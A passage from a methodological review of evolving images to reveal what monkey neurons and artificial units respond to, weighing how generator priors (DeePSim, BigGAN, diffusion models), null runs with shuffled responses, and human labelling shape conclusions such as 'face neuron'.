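Repeating a run helps to separate the two. Ri-10's runs on different days ended in similar but not identical pictures. Ponce and colleagues suggest that the neuron may tolerate such differences, that its responses vary, or that the algorithm takes a different random path each time.

Xiao and Kreiman examined this more closely in artificial units, whose responses need not vary. They ran the search from ten different random starts for each unit. The final activations typically differed by less than 10%, but the images differed in their pixels, so the details that change from one start to the next are not necessary for strong activation. Xiao and Kreiman also blended the codes of two final images for the same unit. In the deeper layers, the halfway image activated the unit less than either original did, so the codes for strongly activating images may lie in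 separate regions or in one curved region.

Details that recur across runs could still come from the generator, so repeated runs from one site reveal little about the neuron unless they are compared with runs from other sites. Ponce and colleagues compared 28 pairs of runs from the same site with 802 pairs from different animals. They tried twenty measures of similarity and tested how well a simple threshold could separate the two kinds of pair. On the measure that worked best for the monkeys, the threshold did about as well for them as for artificial units, with no statistically significant difference.

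The different-site pairs came from different animals because neighbouring electrodes can pick up neurons with similar preferences. This makes the two kinds of pair easier to tell apart. One monkey had its electrodes in the left hemisphere and the others had theirs in the right, so the relevant content should appear on opposite sides of the frame. A difference in position still supports the premise that responses shaped the image, but it doesn't show that the neuron responds to the object and not just its location. A harder test would compare sites in the same area that respond to the same part of the visual field.

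Wang and Ponce (2026) compared images that sites had evolved through two generators. The average similarity was 0.414 for images from the same site and 0.397 for images from different sites. The difference is statistically significant, but given the spread they report, a same-site pair would be more similar than a different-site pair only about 56% of the time.

### Units with known preferences

Researchers can also test the method on units whose best image is already known. In the first layer of CaffeNet, each unit multiplies the pixels in an 11 by 11 patch by fixed weights and adds up the results. The best patch therefore has each colour value as high as possible where its weight is positive and at zero where its weight is negative. Ponce and colleagues found that the evolved images resembled these patches. In the last layer, where each unit stands for a category such as "honeycomb", the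 images matched the labels.

They also built artificial neurons that responded more strongly the closer an image was to a chosen target, such as a monkey's face or a photograph of Neptune. The search recovered images similar to the targets. Xiao and Kreiman built units that were excited by image content in a central disc and suppressed by content in a ring around it, and the evolved images stayed within the disc. Another unit preferred a horizontal pattern in the centre and a vertical one around it, and the search found both patterns.

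These tests show that the procedure can reveal a preference when one exists, which supports a high numerator in the likelihood ratio. They provide much less evidence about the denominator, which is how often a face would appear for a unit that does not respond to faces. Some of the tests are also easier than testing a neuron in IT. When a unit compares the whole image with a target, every wrong pixel lowers its response, whereas a neuron in IT may ignore most of the frame.

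The V1 experiments provide the best test on real neurons. Ponce and colleagues measured each site's preferred orientation separately, using striped patterns called gratings. They then calculated how much of each orientation the evolved image contained within the small patch to which the site responded. The correlation between the two profiles averaged 0.59, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data, and was individually significant in five of the six experiments. Because this comparison does not depend on anyone judging what the image resembles, it is good evidence that the spikes shaped the orientations in the image.

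However, the shuffling took place after the runs had finished, so it estimates how well the two profiles would match by chance, but not what the images would have contained if the spikes had not guided the search. Photographs have more horizontal and vertical contours than oblique ones, and a generator trained on photographs may well share that bias. If the four sites preferred those orientations, part of the 0.59 could have arisen without guidance from the spikes. The area outside the patch could serve as a control, since the generator produced it in the same runs with little influence from the site. If the orientations there matched the site's tuning just as well, the generator would be the more likely source.

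### Paths that follow the generator

Changing the latent code alters the picture a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds* (Wang, 2023) maps these directions for several generators. Wang and Ponce (2022) found that evolution runs travel mainly along the directions that alter the picture most, and that the paths have the mathematical signature of a guided random walk.

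The path forms smooth waves when plotted along the axes on which it varies most. Unguided random walks in many dimensions produce the same waves, so they are little evidence that the path was heading towards a destination.

The preference for certain directions is more informative. CMA-ES is designed to learn which directions raise the score and to sample more widely along them. But Wang and Ponce found that with 4,096 dimensions, CMA-ES learns so slowly that it keeps sampling almost equally in all directions. The preference must therefore have another source, most likely selection. Two codes that produce nearly the same image evoke nearly the same response, so selection has little basis for choosing between codes that differ only in directions that barely change the image.

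On this reading, the preference suggests that the responses guided the search, because a blind search would not favour any direction in the code. But the generator determines which directions change the picture before any neuron is connected. Different units can push the search different ways, but only along that same set of directions.

A picture that stops changing late in a run may not have reached anything the neuron especially prefers. Wang and Ponce report that the codes grow longer during a run, so each step turns the code through a smaller angle and the search settles down. They count this among the reasons CMA-ES works well. But a random walk also tends to lengthen its code over time, so the added length alone could make the picture settle.

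### Recovering selectivity without a generator

The generator may be responsible for the face, so one remedy is to do without it. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, adjusted an image directly, with no generator trained on photographs. They could do this because they used a model instead of a living neuron. TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts brain-scan responses at about 20,000 points on the human cortex, using features from V-JEPA 2, a network trained on video. Both networks are differentiable, so a gradient can pass from the predicted response back to the image.

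For each of seven brain regions, Bladon and Bent searched for a grey image that raised the predicted response in that region relative to the rest of the cortex. They ran the search five times per region with the same settings throughout. The search produced small oriented edges for V1 and larger curves for V4, a later visual area. For MT, which responds to motion, it produced streaks like those in a photograph of a fast-moving object. All five runs for the fusiform face area produced images with eye-like regions, noses or other facial features. The search for the region that responds to places produced sets of straight lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to call scenes.

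Only the target region and the random start varied between these runs, so the consistent differences between regions must come from the model's predictions for them. The faces also cannot come from a generator's tendency to draw faces, a concern Bladon and Bent raise about earlier studies. Their own method still has a mild prior, since it builds the image from a coarse 64 by 64 grid and penalises strong patterns, but neither restriction contains anything resembling a face.

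The result is strong evidence about TRIBE v2 and indirect evidence about the brain. The image shows what raises the model's prediction, and a network can predict accurately for ordinary videos but poorly for strange synthetic images. The optimised face image raised the predicted response to 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face and −0.02 for random noise. Nobody has yet shown that the image would have the same effect on a person. Bladon and Bent say that claims about the cortex would require further tests with people or brain scans.

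They also openly replaced one of the five face images in their main figure with the clearest face the method had produced. The conclusion probably still holds, since the other four images show facial features too, but the figure no longer shows how clear a typical face is. Their noise images provide a baseline for the predicted response but not for the content of the pictures. To get a baseline for content, they could run the same search on 104 randomly chosen points on the cortex, the number in their face region, and ask people who do not know the targets to sort the resulting images.

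### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain data

Studies that reconstruct images from brain scans show what can happen without such a baseline. In them, a person looks at a photograph in a scanner, a trained model translates the brain activity into a latent code, and a generator turns the code into a picture. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) examined one method that generated five pictures for each photograph and kept the one most similar to the photograph.

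They shuffled each voxel's values among the test photographs, independently of the other voxels. The shuffled data contained realistic values but no information about which photograph the person had seen. With the same best-of-five selection, the method still produced convincing matches.

Part of the explanation is that the photographs fell into only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the same clusters appeared in the training and test sets. If the generator, given shuffled data, produced pictures from 40 equally common clusters at random, five attempts would include the right cluster about 12% of the time, which is often enough to provide a figure's worth of successful examples. The generator made every picture look realistic whether or not it was right. When Shirakawa and colleagues tried the method and a similar one on a different dataset, both produced realistic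 pictures even for people who had looked at simple geometric shapes.

An evolution run is less exposed to this failure because the spikes influence the search repeatedly, and there is no target photograph for choosing the best of five results. But researchers make a similar selection when they choose which runs to publish.

Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, propose a measure of how much a reconstruction depends on the brain. Their review covers attempts to reconstruct what people imagine, where nobody can check the result against the real image. They take the trained system, feed it brain activity from a different trial, and keep the generator and its random seeds the same. The neural dependence, Λ, is the drop in the score:

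Λ = (average score with the real activity) − (average score with the substituted activity).

If the substitute comes from a trial with any other image, a system that recognises only the category can still get a positive Λ. A positive Λ requires information about the particular image only when the substitute comes from a different image in the same category. A conventional accuracy score can hide whether a system has information beyond the category. For example, a system that always identifies which of ten categories an image belongs to, but has no other information about it, will choose the correct image over a random alternative about 95% of the time.

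Zhang and colleagues present Λ as a proposal that still needs validation. They looked for controls of this kind in ten published studies and found that one reported a suitable control in full and five did so in part. The study with the full control classified brain signals and produced no images.

### Running the search without the neuron's guidance

A null run for an evolved image would start from the same 40 codes and use the same generator and algorithm settings as the real run. In each generation, the computer would randomly assign 40 firing rates to the images before scoring the codes. It would need to draw a new assignment every time, because a code that kept a high score by chance would dominate the run. The spread of scores, and therefore the strength of selection, would stay the same, but the scores would no longer depend on the images.

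This control can be run without a monkey, because shuffled responses no longer depend on the images and a computer can reuse firing rates from an earlier session. XDREAM standardises the scores within each generation, so the gradual rise in firing rate does not affect selection. Anyone with the generator, the code and a set of recorded spikes could do hundreds of null runs.

If the computer replays responses that a second unit gave to different images, the result is another null run, with a more realistic order of responses. If the second unit instead responds live to the images on the screen, it guides the search towards its own preferences. That run shows whether a picture is specific to the first unit or whether many units would lead to something similar. The second unit should come from a different electrode array if the aim is to find clearly different preferences, and from the same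 area for a demanding comparison.

The null run also has to last as long as the real one, because random changes accumulate and move the images further from the starting textures. Its final images have to be selected in the same way. The final images that Ponce and colleagues print for Ri-10 are averages of the five best images in the last generation, so a null run should average its own top five by shuffled score. If researchers choose a few striking results from 46 real runs, they should make 46 null runs and have someone choose the most striking of those too. People who do not know which images came from real runs can then judge both sets.

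Ponce and colleagues do not report evolving images from shuffled responses, and neither do Xiao and Kreiman in the main text of their simulation study. Other laboratories may have run this control. In these two studies, the comparisons with random images, other sites and shuffled tuning data each cover only part of what that control would.

The number of null runs matters because they may rarely produce a face. If none of 50 null runs produced one, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. About 150 runs without a face would lower that limit to 2%, the rate used to calculate the likelihood ratio of 45 in the earlier example.

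The V1 experiments would be a good place to begin because their score needs no human judgement. Researchers could measure the orientation content of each null image and correlate it with the site's tuning. The contribution of the spikes would be 0.59 minus the average correlation for the null runs, which may or may not be close to 0.01. For IT, judges could use each site's responses to photographs to try to match evolved pictures to sites. If they could tell face sites from place sites but not one face site from another, the spikes would have contributed the category, but there would be no evidence that they contributed the particular face.

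## What the generator contributes, and what a second generator shows

Null runs would show what a generator draws when no neuron guides it, but not what it is unable to draw. Those limits matter for the second premise, that the generator could have drawn the rival features as well as F. If a neuron responds equally to faces and bicycles but the generator can draw only faces, every successful run will end in a face.

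### Range and prior

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. DeePSim, the generator that Ponce and colleagues used, has a code of only 4,096 numbers, and Wang and Ponce (2026) report that about 500 directions within the code are enough to capture the variation in its images. Nearly every possible image therefore lies outside the generator's range, the set of images it can produce. Most of those images are static and don't matter here, but the limit is a problem if the range does not come close to the features that a neuron might respond to.

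Since every G(z) is itself an image x, the unit's highest response within the range cannot exceed its highest response overall:

max f(G(z)) ≤ max f(x).

If the image that excites the neuron most lies outside the generator's range, the search cannot find it, however the neuron responds. The search returns the best substitute it can find, and nothing in the picture shows that a better image exists. Suppose a generator could draw only in shades of grey and the neuron responded to red. The search might still settle on whichever grey excites the neuron most, and the final picture would suggest that the neuron prefers a certain brightness. The only clue would be a low firing rate, and the experimenters would need to test the neuron with a red photograph to know that the rate was low.

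The prior determines which images within the range are easy to reach. A crude search might draw codes at random and stop at the first image whose response passes a threshold. If one code in 100 gives a face and one in 10,000 gives a bicycle, and the unit responds equally to both, the search will end on a face 100 times as often as on a bicycle. Even if bicycles passed the threshold twice as often as faces, it would still end on a face 50 times as often. An evolutionary search does better because it builds on partial successes. But the experimenters choose its starting codes and step size, so the prior in a real run depends on those settings as well as on the generator.

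*Feature Visualization* describes the choice of prior as a tradeoff. Weak priors avoid misleading correlations, but the resulting images have less to do with how the network is used. Strong priors give realistic images but risk importing correlations from the training photographs, so it can be hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the prior. This weakens the lawn mower argument, which took grass in a synthesized image as evidence that the unit responds to grass. If a generator was trained on photographs of mowers on lawns, it may add grass to any mower it draws. The grass would then be no better evidence about the unit than it was in the photographs.

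### Units whose training is known

Nguyen and colleagues tested the prior by training three networks on 2,000 categories each. The first thousand were ordinary ImageNet categories, and the second thousand contained doctored photographs. They cut each of these photographs into quarters and shuffled the quarters for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. They then used gradients to find images that activated units in each group, using the same generator throughout, which had been trained only on ordinary photographs.

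The units for ordinary categories mostly produced coherent, sharp, naturally coloured pictures, while those for doctored categories produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail. This is good evidence that DeePSim can produce images well beyond the range of ordinary photographs, and that a unit can override the generator's prior on layout, colour and sharpness. The test was favourable, however, because all three networks had the same design as CaffeNet, the network whose features the generator had learned to turn back into pictures.

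Another of their experiments comes closer to what the second premise requires. Some units produced odd pictures, such as the "school bus" unit, whose picture showed a bus off to one side of the frame. The generator might have been unable to draw a whole bus. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues took five such categories, moved the standard, well-framed photographs from each into a new category, and trained a new network. Standard photographs had made up only 2% of the school bus category, compared with 31% for table lamps, which the method had drawn well. The unit for the new school bus category produced entire buses with wheels and windows. The generator could therefore draw a whole bus, and the odd picture reflected what the original unit had learned from its photographs.

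They also found things that DeePSim does badly. It does not draw the faces of people and other animals well. For the monkey experiments, this means that a neuron that responds to faces could easily steer the search to something unconvincing, so the lack of a face is weak evidence against face selectivity. When a face does emerge, the generator's habits are a less likely explanation than they would be for a generator that draws faces readily. (Rough face-like blobs could still be common, which null runs would reveal.)

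The choice of code affects whether the picture shows an object. Nguyen and colleagues compared generators that rebuild photographs from different layers of the same network. With codes from the convolutional layers, where each number describes a small patch, the search typically produced repeated fragments. With codes from the fully connected layers, where each number depends on the whole frame, it produced coherent objects. A unit might therefore seem to respond to a texture or to an object, depending on which codes were used.

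### Two generators on the same neuron

Wang and Ponce made the comparison on living neurons, using each neuron's responses to guide two generators in the same session. They used DeePSim and BigGAN. BigGAN learned to produce near-photographic pictures of ImageNet's thousand categories from a code of 256 numbers. Half of the numbers set the category, or a blend of categories, and the other half set details such as pose and size.

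They used the Fréchet inception distance to measure how far each generator's output is from real photographs. It compares the statistics of two sets of images as described by a trained network, and identical sets score 0. On samples of 50,000 images, the distance from ImageNet was about 10 for BigGAN, 197 for DeePSim and 416 for white noise. BigGAN's distance rose to 44 when it was given random category numbers instead of those for real categories. This figure is more relevant to a search that can blend categories, and it is about the same as the distance between ImageNet and COCO, another collection of real photographs (43.6).

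These distances describe what the generators tend to produce. Wang and Ponce also tested what they are able to produce, by searching for the code that most closely reproduced each of 101 random photographs from a collection called EcoSet. BigGAN's output looks more photographic than DeePSim's, but it was much worse at reproducing a given photograph. The median correlation between the pixels of the photograph and those of the copy was 0.60 for BigGAN and 0.89 for DeePSim. BigGAN often matched the overall colour but put a single human-like object in the middle, whatever the photograph showed. Its lower correlation may be partly due to the search, which might have missed better codes, and pixel correlation is a poor measure of fine detail.

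The experiments used two monkeys with electrodes in V1, V4 and the posterior inferior temporal cortex (PIT). In each session, one recorded site drove two searches, one per generator. The computer mixed the two sets of images at random, so any drift in the recording or in the monkey's alertness affected both. Wang and Ponce ran 170 paired sessions and dropped 16 that were unstable or too short, leaving 154, 90 from one monkey and 64 from the other. The sessions came from 87 electrode locations, and one location supplied nine of them.

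One PIT site shows why the second generator matters. The search through DeePSim went from shapeless texture to a brown curved surface, while the search through BigGAN went from something like an alpaca to a bird-like creature on grass. The final images evoked similar firing rates. Wang and Ponce suggest that the site responded to a curved edge, which the DeePSim image isolates and the bird's neck also contains. With BigGAN alone, the site would have looked like a bird detector. Interviewed for *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons "Want"* (John, 2026), Wang says that labels such as "cat neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap".

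### Where each generator succeeded

Wang and Ponce counted a search as successful if the firing rate in some pair of consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two (p < 0.01).

| Area | Sessions | Successes with DeePSim | Successes with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| PIT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

This criterion is somewhat generous because it uses the best pair of generations from the whole run. Wang and Ponce report the same pattern across areas under other criteria, but the zero for V1 depends on the threshold, since two of the ten BigGAN searches pass at p < 0.05.

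A search can fail because of the generator rather than the neuron. The same ten V1 sites guided the search successfully every time with DeePSim, but an experimenter who had only BigGAN might have concluded that V1 neurons cannot guide a search, or that they have no clear preferences.

BigGAN's first images evoked more firing than DeePSim's in all three areas, but in V1 and V4 DeePSim overtook it within a few generations. In the 24 V4 sessions where both searches succeeded, the final response averaged 0.90 of the session's maximum for DeePSim and 0.78 for BigGAN. BigGAN's prior gave it better starting images, but the search improved them less, because of either the range of images BigGAN can produce or the paths available through that range. BigGAN may be unable to change a small patch without changing the whole object. Wang and Ponce also compared the generators on artificial units, where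 they could use gradients to guide the search. Over 97,730 runs with several search methods, the median activation was 5.22 through DeePSim and 1.12 through BigGAN, so better search methods did not close the gap for those units.

BigGAN draws an object nearly every time, so almost all of its images from PIT would show objects. DeePSim's images excited the same PIT sites about as strongly by the end, without containing whole objects. The presence of an object in a BigGAN image is therefore not evidence that the neuron needs one.

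Wang and Ponce also varied BigGAN's final images along 10 to 20 directions in the code. After runs that had raised the firing rate strongly, about half of the directions that affected the response (178 of 342) gave a bell-shaped curve, with the peak inside the tested span. After weaker runs, only a quarter did. A bell-shaped curve shows that the search reached a peak among the nearby images that BigGAN can draw, but it provides no information about images outside BigGAN's range.

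### What the paired pictures share

The two pictures from a session usually look different overall, but Wang and Ponce argue that they share local motifs. At one site, BigGAN produced a dark rounded object with an orange-red centre, while DeePSim produced a jumble of colours with a similar orange-red patch in the same place.

To check this, they made a mask for each search that marks the parts of the image most closely tied to the firing rate. They divided each image into a 13 by 13 grid, described every square with features from AlexNet, and measured how well each square's features predicted the site's responses over the whole run. The masks from the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when the same site had driven both searches and 0.004 when different sites had. The same-site correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.60, so at some sites the two masks did not match.

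A mask shows where the relevant content is but not what it is. A neuron responds to the same region of the visual field whichever generator supplies the images, so its two masks should overlap somewhat even if they contain entirely different features. The regression weights are better evidence about content, because they show which AlexNet features predicted the responses. Their median correlation was 0.034 for searches on the same site and 0.003 for randomly chosen other channels. The effect size Wang and Ponce report implies that a same-site correlation would be higher than a random one about 60% of the time. They also measured whether the resemblance between the two pictures is concentrated in small patches. The average score was 0.0017 for the same site and 0.0016 for different sites, a very small but statistically very reliable difference.

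They consider a rival explanation, that a site responds to several unrelated things and each generator finds a different one. They favour the explanation based on local motifs, and the averages support it. The rival explanation remains possible for individual sites whose pictures have nothing visible in common.

Images from the two generators can score equally well and still differ in when they evoke spikes. The searches scored each image by the average firing rate it evoked from 50 to 200 milliseconds after it appeared. In PIT, DeePSim's images evoked more firing from 50 to 90 milliseconds and BigGAN's evoked more from 110 milliseconds onwards, so the differences roughly cancel in the average. A shorter counting window would have favoured one generator or the other, and might have led the searches to different pictures. Sites with a larger difference in timing tended to have less similar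 pictures (r = −0.29), though timing accounts for only about 9% of the variation in similarity. The difference in average firing rate did not predict similarity.

### How strong the agreement is

Wang and Ponce compared whole pictures by calculating the similarity between the ResNet-50 features of the best image from each search. Images from the same site had an average similarity of 0.414 (standard deviation 0.084) across 154 matched pairs, one per session. Pairing each DeePSim image with the BigGAN images from the other 153 sessions gave 154 × 153 = 23,562 unmatched pairs, with an average similarity of 0.397 (standard deviation 0.078).

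The gap of 0.017 (p = 0.009) is small compared with the spread. If both sets of similarities are roughly bell-shaped, the difference between a random matched pair and a random unmatched pair has an average of 0.017 and a standard deviation of

√(0.084² + 0.078²) ≈ 0.115.

The probability that the matched pair is the more similar one is then Φ(0.017 / 0.115) ≈ 0.56, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, compared with 0.50 for guessing. A similarity one standard deviation above the unmatched average is about 1.2 times as likely in a matched pair as in an unmatched one, and a similarity two standard deviations above is about 1.7 times as likely. A resemblance between one site's two pictures is therefore very weak evidence that the site's own preferences produced it.

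The 56% figure probably understates the agreement, because it is calculated from all 154 sessions, and both searches succeeded in only 87 of them, even at p < 0.05. There is little reason to expect the final image of a failed search to match anything. If the gap came entirely from those 87 sessions, it would be about 0.030 among them, and the figure would rise to about 60%.

The unmatched pairs are also a strict baseline, because they come from the same two monkeys and often from neighbouring electrodes, so many of the sites probably have similar preferences. By Wang and Ponce's counts, about 310 unmatched pairs come from the same electrode on different days, which is too few to change the result.

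Another reply is that the images agree only in places, so comparing whole pictures dilutes the agreement. Wang and Ponce addressed this by fitting a model to each search's images and responses and generating a new image that emphasises the features the model relied on. They compared the new images using six layers from three kinds of network. The matched pairs were more similar in all six layers, but the same calculation gives only 56% to 59%, so emphasising the important features did not help much.

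A ranking test would be more informative than any of these averages. It would order the 154 BigGAN images by their similarity to one DeePSim image and record the rank of that image's true partner. Ranking removes the spread caused by pictures that resemble almost everything. If there were no agreement, the partner would on average rank in the middle.

### Two generators trained on the same photographs

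DeePSim and BigGAN both learned from ImageNet, and so did the standard networks that Wang and Ponce used to measure similarity. AlexNet, which they used for the masks, is even more closely connected to DeePSim. Nguyen and colleagues explain that DeePSim was trained with a comparison network that was nearly a copy of AlexNet, cut off at the pooling step after the fifth convolutional layer. The masks use features from that same convolutional layer.

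This shared ancestry cannot explain why matched pairs are more similar than unmatched ones, because a bias that both generators have applies to all the pairs. But it can explain why someone would describe both pictures in the same way. Suppose a site responds to a pale curved edge above a dark area. Both generators might turn the edge into part of an animal, because more than a hundred of ImageNet's thousand categories are dog breeds and many others are birds and other animals. The two pictures would then seem to confirm each other.

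In the earlier example, a convincing picture had a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.02 = 45. Two independent generators would give a combined ratio of 45 × 45 = 2,025. But suppose the second generator learned from the same photographs as the first, so that when the claim is false and the first produces an animal anyway, the second also does so 30% of the time. The second picture then contributes a ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, and the combined ratio is 135. The 30% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure.

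Wang and Ponce recommend using several generators to guard against "human-centric priors or architecture-specific artifacts". Adding BigGAN helps rule out such artifacts, because a brown curve that appears through both generators is unlikely to be a quirk of DeePSim's design. Adding it helps much less with human-centric priors, since both generators were trained on photographs that people took, selected and labelled.

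When the two generators give different results, we can't tell why, because they differ in too many ways. One had ten successes in V1 and the other had none, which could be due to the size of the code, the category labels, the training method or the starting images. Wang and Ponce acknowledge that they did not isolate these factors, and suggest that later studies vary them one at a time.

### Methods that share less

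Experimenters can instead optimise the pixels directly, without a generator. This requires a gradient, so they first record a neuron's responses to many photographs and train a digital twin, a network that predicts those responses. They then adjust an image to raise the twin's prediction and show the result to the animal. Walker and colleagues (2019) did this for single neurons in mice, and Bashivan and colleagues (2019) for populations of neurons in macaques. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* (2019) describes a version for monkey V1 that starts from white noise and can target any firing rate, so it can also show what produces a moderate response.

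Without a generator, no trained prior can add an animal to the picture, but ImageNet can still influence the result through the twin. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), for example, the twin learned from responses to 5,100 ImageNet photographs. If those photographs lack a feature, the twin has no data on how the neuron responds to it.

But the twin's mistakes are easier to catch than the generator's additions. If the twin is wrong about a neuron, its image will probably fail to excite that neuron when the animal sees it. If a generator adds a bird to a curve that the neuron responds to, the image still excites the neuron, so the addition can't be detected from the firing rate. The pixel method is therefore a better check on DeePSim than BigGAN is, provided that the images are then shown to the animal. Bladon and Bent's faces, which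 were also made without a generator, have not yet been tested this way.

Images made this way tend to look unnatural, as *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) points out, and they can exploit quirks of the twin. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, address both problems with a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps. At each step they add a push towards a higher predicted response. In outline, the method favours images with a high value of

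log p(x) + λ f(x),

where p(x) is how probable the image is under the diffusion model and λ sets the weight of the response. An image a thousand times less probable than another needs a response that is higher by ln(1000) / λ ≈ 6.9 / λ to compete with it. The strength of the prior is thus an explicit setting, which an experimenter could vary while keeping the neuron and the generator the same.

Researchers used a diffusion model to generate images for digital twins of neurons in macaque V4. Images made for one kind of twin transferred better to a different kind than images from plain pixel optimisation did, so here the prior removed errors instead of adding them. The researchers expect their images to excite real neurons at least as well as pixel-optimised ones, but they compared the images only on models. Their diffusion model was also trained on ImageNet, and they cite a warning that extra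 priors can obscure a model's biases.

Another method needs neither a generator nor a gradient. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) used it on artificial units, alongside an ImageNet-trained generator. The method shows a unit 2,500 random blurred spots, weights each spot by the unit's response, and adds them up. It then adds new spots to the resulting image and repeats the process 100 times, which takes 250,000 images in total. At Wang and Ponce's rate of four images per second, a monkey would have to watch for over 17 hours, so an experiment on a living neuron would need a much shorter version.

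Several newer systems replace ImageNet-trained generators with diffusion models that start from an embedding, a list of numbers that describes an image's content. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) search for an embedding that raises the predicted response of a human brain region, then turn it into a picture. They check the picture with a second prediction model that played no part in the search. This is a useful precaution because turning the embedding into a picture could lose whatever raised the prediction. For the amygdala, they also showed images to new participants in a scanner, and the measured responses were consistent with the predictions.

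*Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses brain responses to shape the prior itself. This makes it easier to generate images that raise or lower a region's predicted activity, but much harder to tell which parts of an image came from the prior. *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) guides a diffusion model with EEG, which is electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Most of its tests use simulated EEG, and some were run on people.

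| Work | What draws the image | What guides the search |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ponce | DeePSim and BigGAN, both trained on ImageNet | Spikes from monkey neurons |
| *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* | Direct changes to pixels | Digital twins of monkey V1 neurons |
| Pierzchlewicz and colleagues | Diffusion model trained on ImageNet | Digital twins of monkey V4 neurons |
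| Chen and colleagues | Diffusion model guided by a vision-language embedding | Predicted activity of human brain regions |
| Zhao and colleagues | Diffusion model guided by CLIP, an embedding trained on images and text | Predicted activity of brain regions, or artificial units |
| Li and colleagues | Diffusion model guided by CLIP | Simulated or real EEG |

These embeddings depend less on ImageNet, but they come from models trained on images together with text, so a search through them is likely to favour things that people mention in captions. That bias is a drawback when the question is whether a neuron responds to a nameable object or to a curve. Brain regions and EEG also pool the activity of very many neurons, so none of these three systems has yet been used to check a result for a single neuron.

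### Changing one factor at a time

A better second generator would differ from DeePSim in a single respect, and Xiao and Kreiman already have one. They trained a version of DeePSim on Places, a collection that mainly shows scenes instead of objects, and replaced the ImageNet classifier with one trained on scenes. This version raised the activation of artificial units about as well as the original. They compared the activations but not what the pictures showed, so the obvious next step is to run both versions on the same monkey neuron and compare the pictures. If the original produces a brown body with a pinkish head and the Places version produces a brown boulder, then the neuron's responses probably explain the brown curve in both pictures, and training on ImageNet probably explains the body.

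The most informative change for testing a claim about faces would be to remove every photograph of a person or animal from the generator's training set. The classifier that supplies the code and the network that compares features would also need retraining on the reduced set, because either could otherwise pass on information about faces. If optimizing for the neurons still produced faces, and null runs did not, the faces could not have come from the training photographs. If no face appeared, the result would be ambiguous, because the generator might no longer be able to produce one.

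The layer that supplies the code is another factor to vary, since Nguyen and colleagues found that it can determine whether the resulting images show fragments or whole objects. The starting images are another, since Wang and Ponce's searches began from textures in one generator and from objects in the other. Xiao and Kreiman have converted photographs into starting codes for artificial units, and the same approach could give two generators nearly the same starting image.

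Each generator also needs a range check on the neuron itself before the run. The experimenters would choose photographs of F and of its rivals, find the code that best reproduces each one, and show the neuron both the photographs and the copies. Suppose a photograph of a bicycle evokes 40 spikes per second and its copy evokes 10, while a face evokes 40 in both forms. The generator has failed to reproduce something the neuron responds to in the bicycle, so a run that ends in a face doesn't show which of the two the neuron prefers. Showing 20 photographs and their 20 copies ten times each, at four images per second, would take less than two minutes.

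## Naming the feature in the image

Even if the neuron's responses shaped the picture and the generator could have drawn the alternatives, someone still has to look at the picture and name what it shows. The third premise is that the named feature is in the picture and makes the neuron respond.

### Researchers who know the monkeys

Yong (2019), in *AI Evolved These Creepy Images to Please a Monkey's Brain*, describes a run at Harvard in April 2018 on a monkey named Ringo. A pale oval emerged from a grey haze, with two black dots on it and a black line beneath them. Then a red patch appeared beside the oval, which reminded the researchers of the red collar on the monkey in the opposite cage. "We all looked at it and said, 'Oh, that's Anthony,'" Margaret Livingstone recalled. A few days later, another neuron's picture reminded them of Diane, a caretaker who wears a white mask.

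Ringo's neuron may well have selected the dots and the oval. But the viewers chose the name "Anthony" after seeing the picture, and they also drew on what they knew about the room. Yong mentions the risk of "a glorified Rorschach test" and reports that the team used an algorithm to check what they saw.

For that check, Ponce and colleagues ran each evolved image through AlexNet and recorded the 4,096 numbers in its layer fc6. They then searched about 100,000 labelled photographs for those whose fc6 numbers correlated most strongly with the image's. The image evolved by one neuron, Ri-17, showed a pink shape with a dark outline, and inside it two dark circles with a dark vertical line between them. The nine photographs that matched this image most closely showed cats, dogs and monkeys. The closest 100 photographs had an average correlation of 0.38 with the image, compared with 0.06 for 100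 from the middle of the ranking.

They did the same for every run and counted the labels. For monkey Ri, whose electrodes were in an area that prefers faces, the best matches included "macaques", "toy terrier" and "Windsor tie" (whose photographs show faces and bodies). For monkey Y1, whose electrodes were mostly in an area that prefers places, they included "espresso maker", "whiskey jug" and "rock beauty" (a fish).

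This procedure removes the researchers' visual judgment from the matching, but it is not independent of the generator. The generator turns fc6 codes back into pictures, so running an evolved image through AlexNet roughly recovers the code that the search had reached, and the "closest" photographs are the ones with similar codes. An image from a null run would also have closest photographs with labels. Matching the null images would show how often the label "macaque" appears in null runs, and using a network trained on different photographs would make the matching more independent.

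This objection doesn't explain why one monkey's images matched macaques and the other's matched espresso makers, because both sets came from the same generator and went through the same layer.

The labels still need interpreting. Ponce and colleagues saw that the matching photographs for Y1 all contained long contours, and nobody concluded that its neurons detect espresso makers. The label "macaque" needs interpreting too. When they visualised the fc6 units that Ri-17's image activated most, they found that all of these units preferred round tan or pink regions with small dark spots. That description fits the image as well as "monkey" does, and we can't use the matching to choose between them.

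### Asking people who know nothing about the neurons

Several members of the same team later put the question to outsiders. Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, measured each unit's preference with a face selectivity index,

FSI = (r_face − r_object) / (r_face + r_object),

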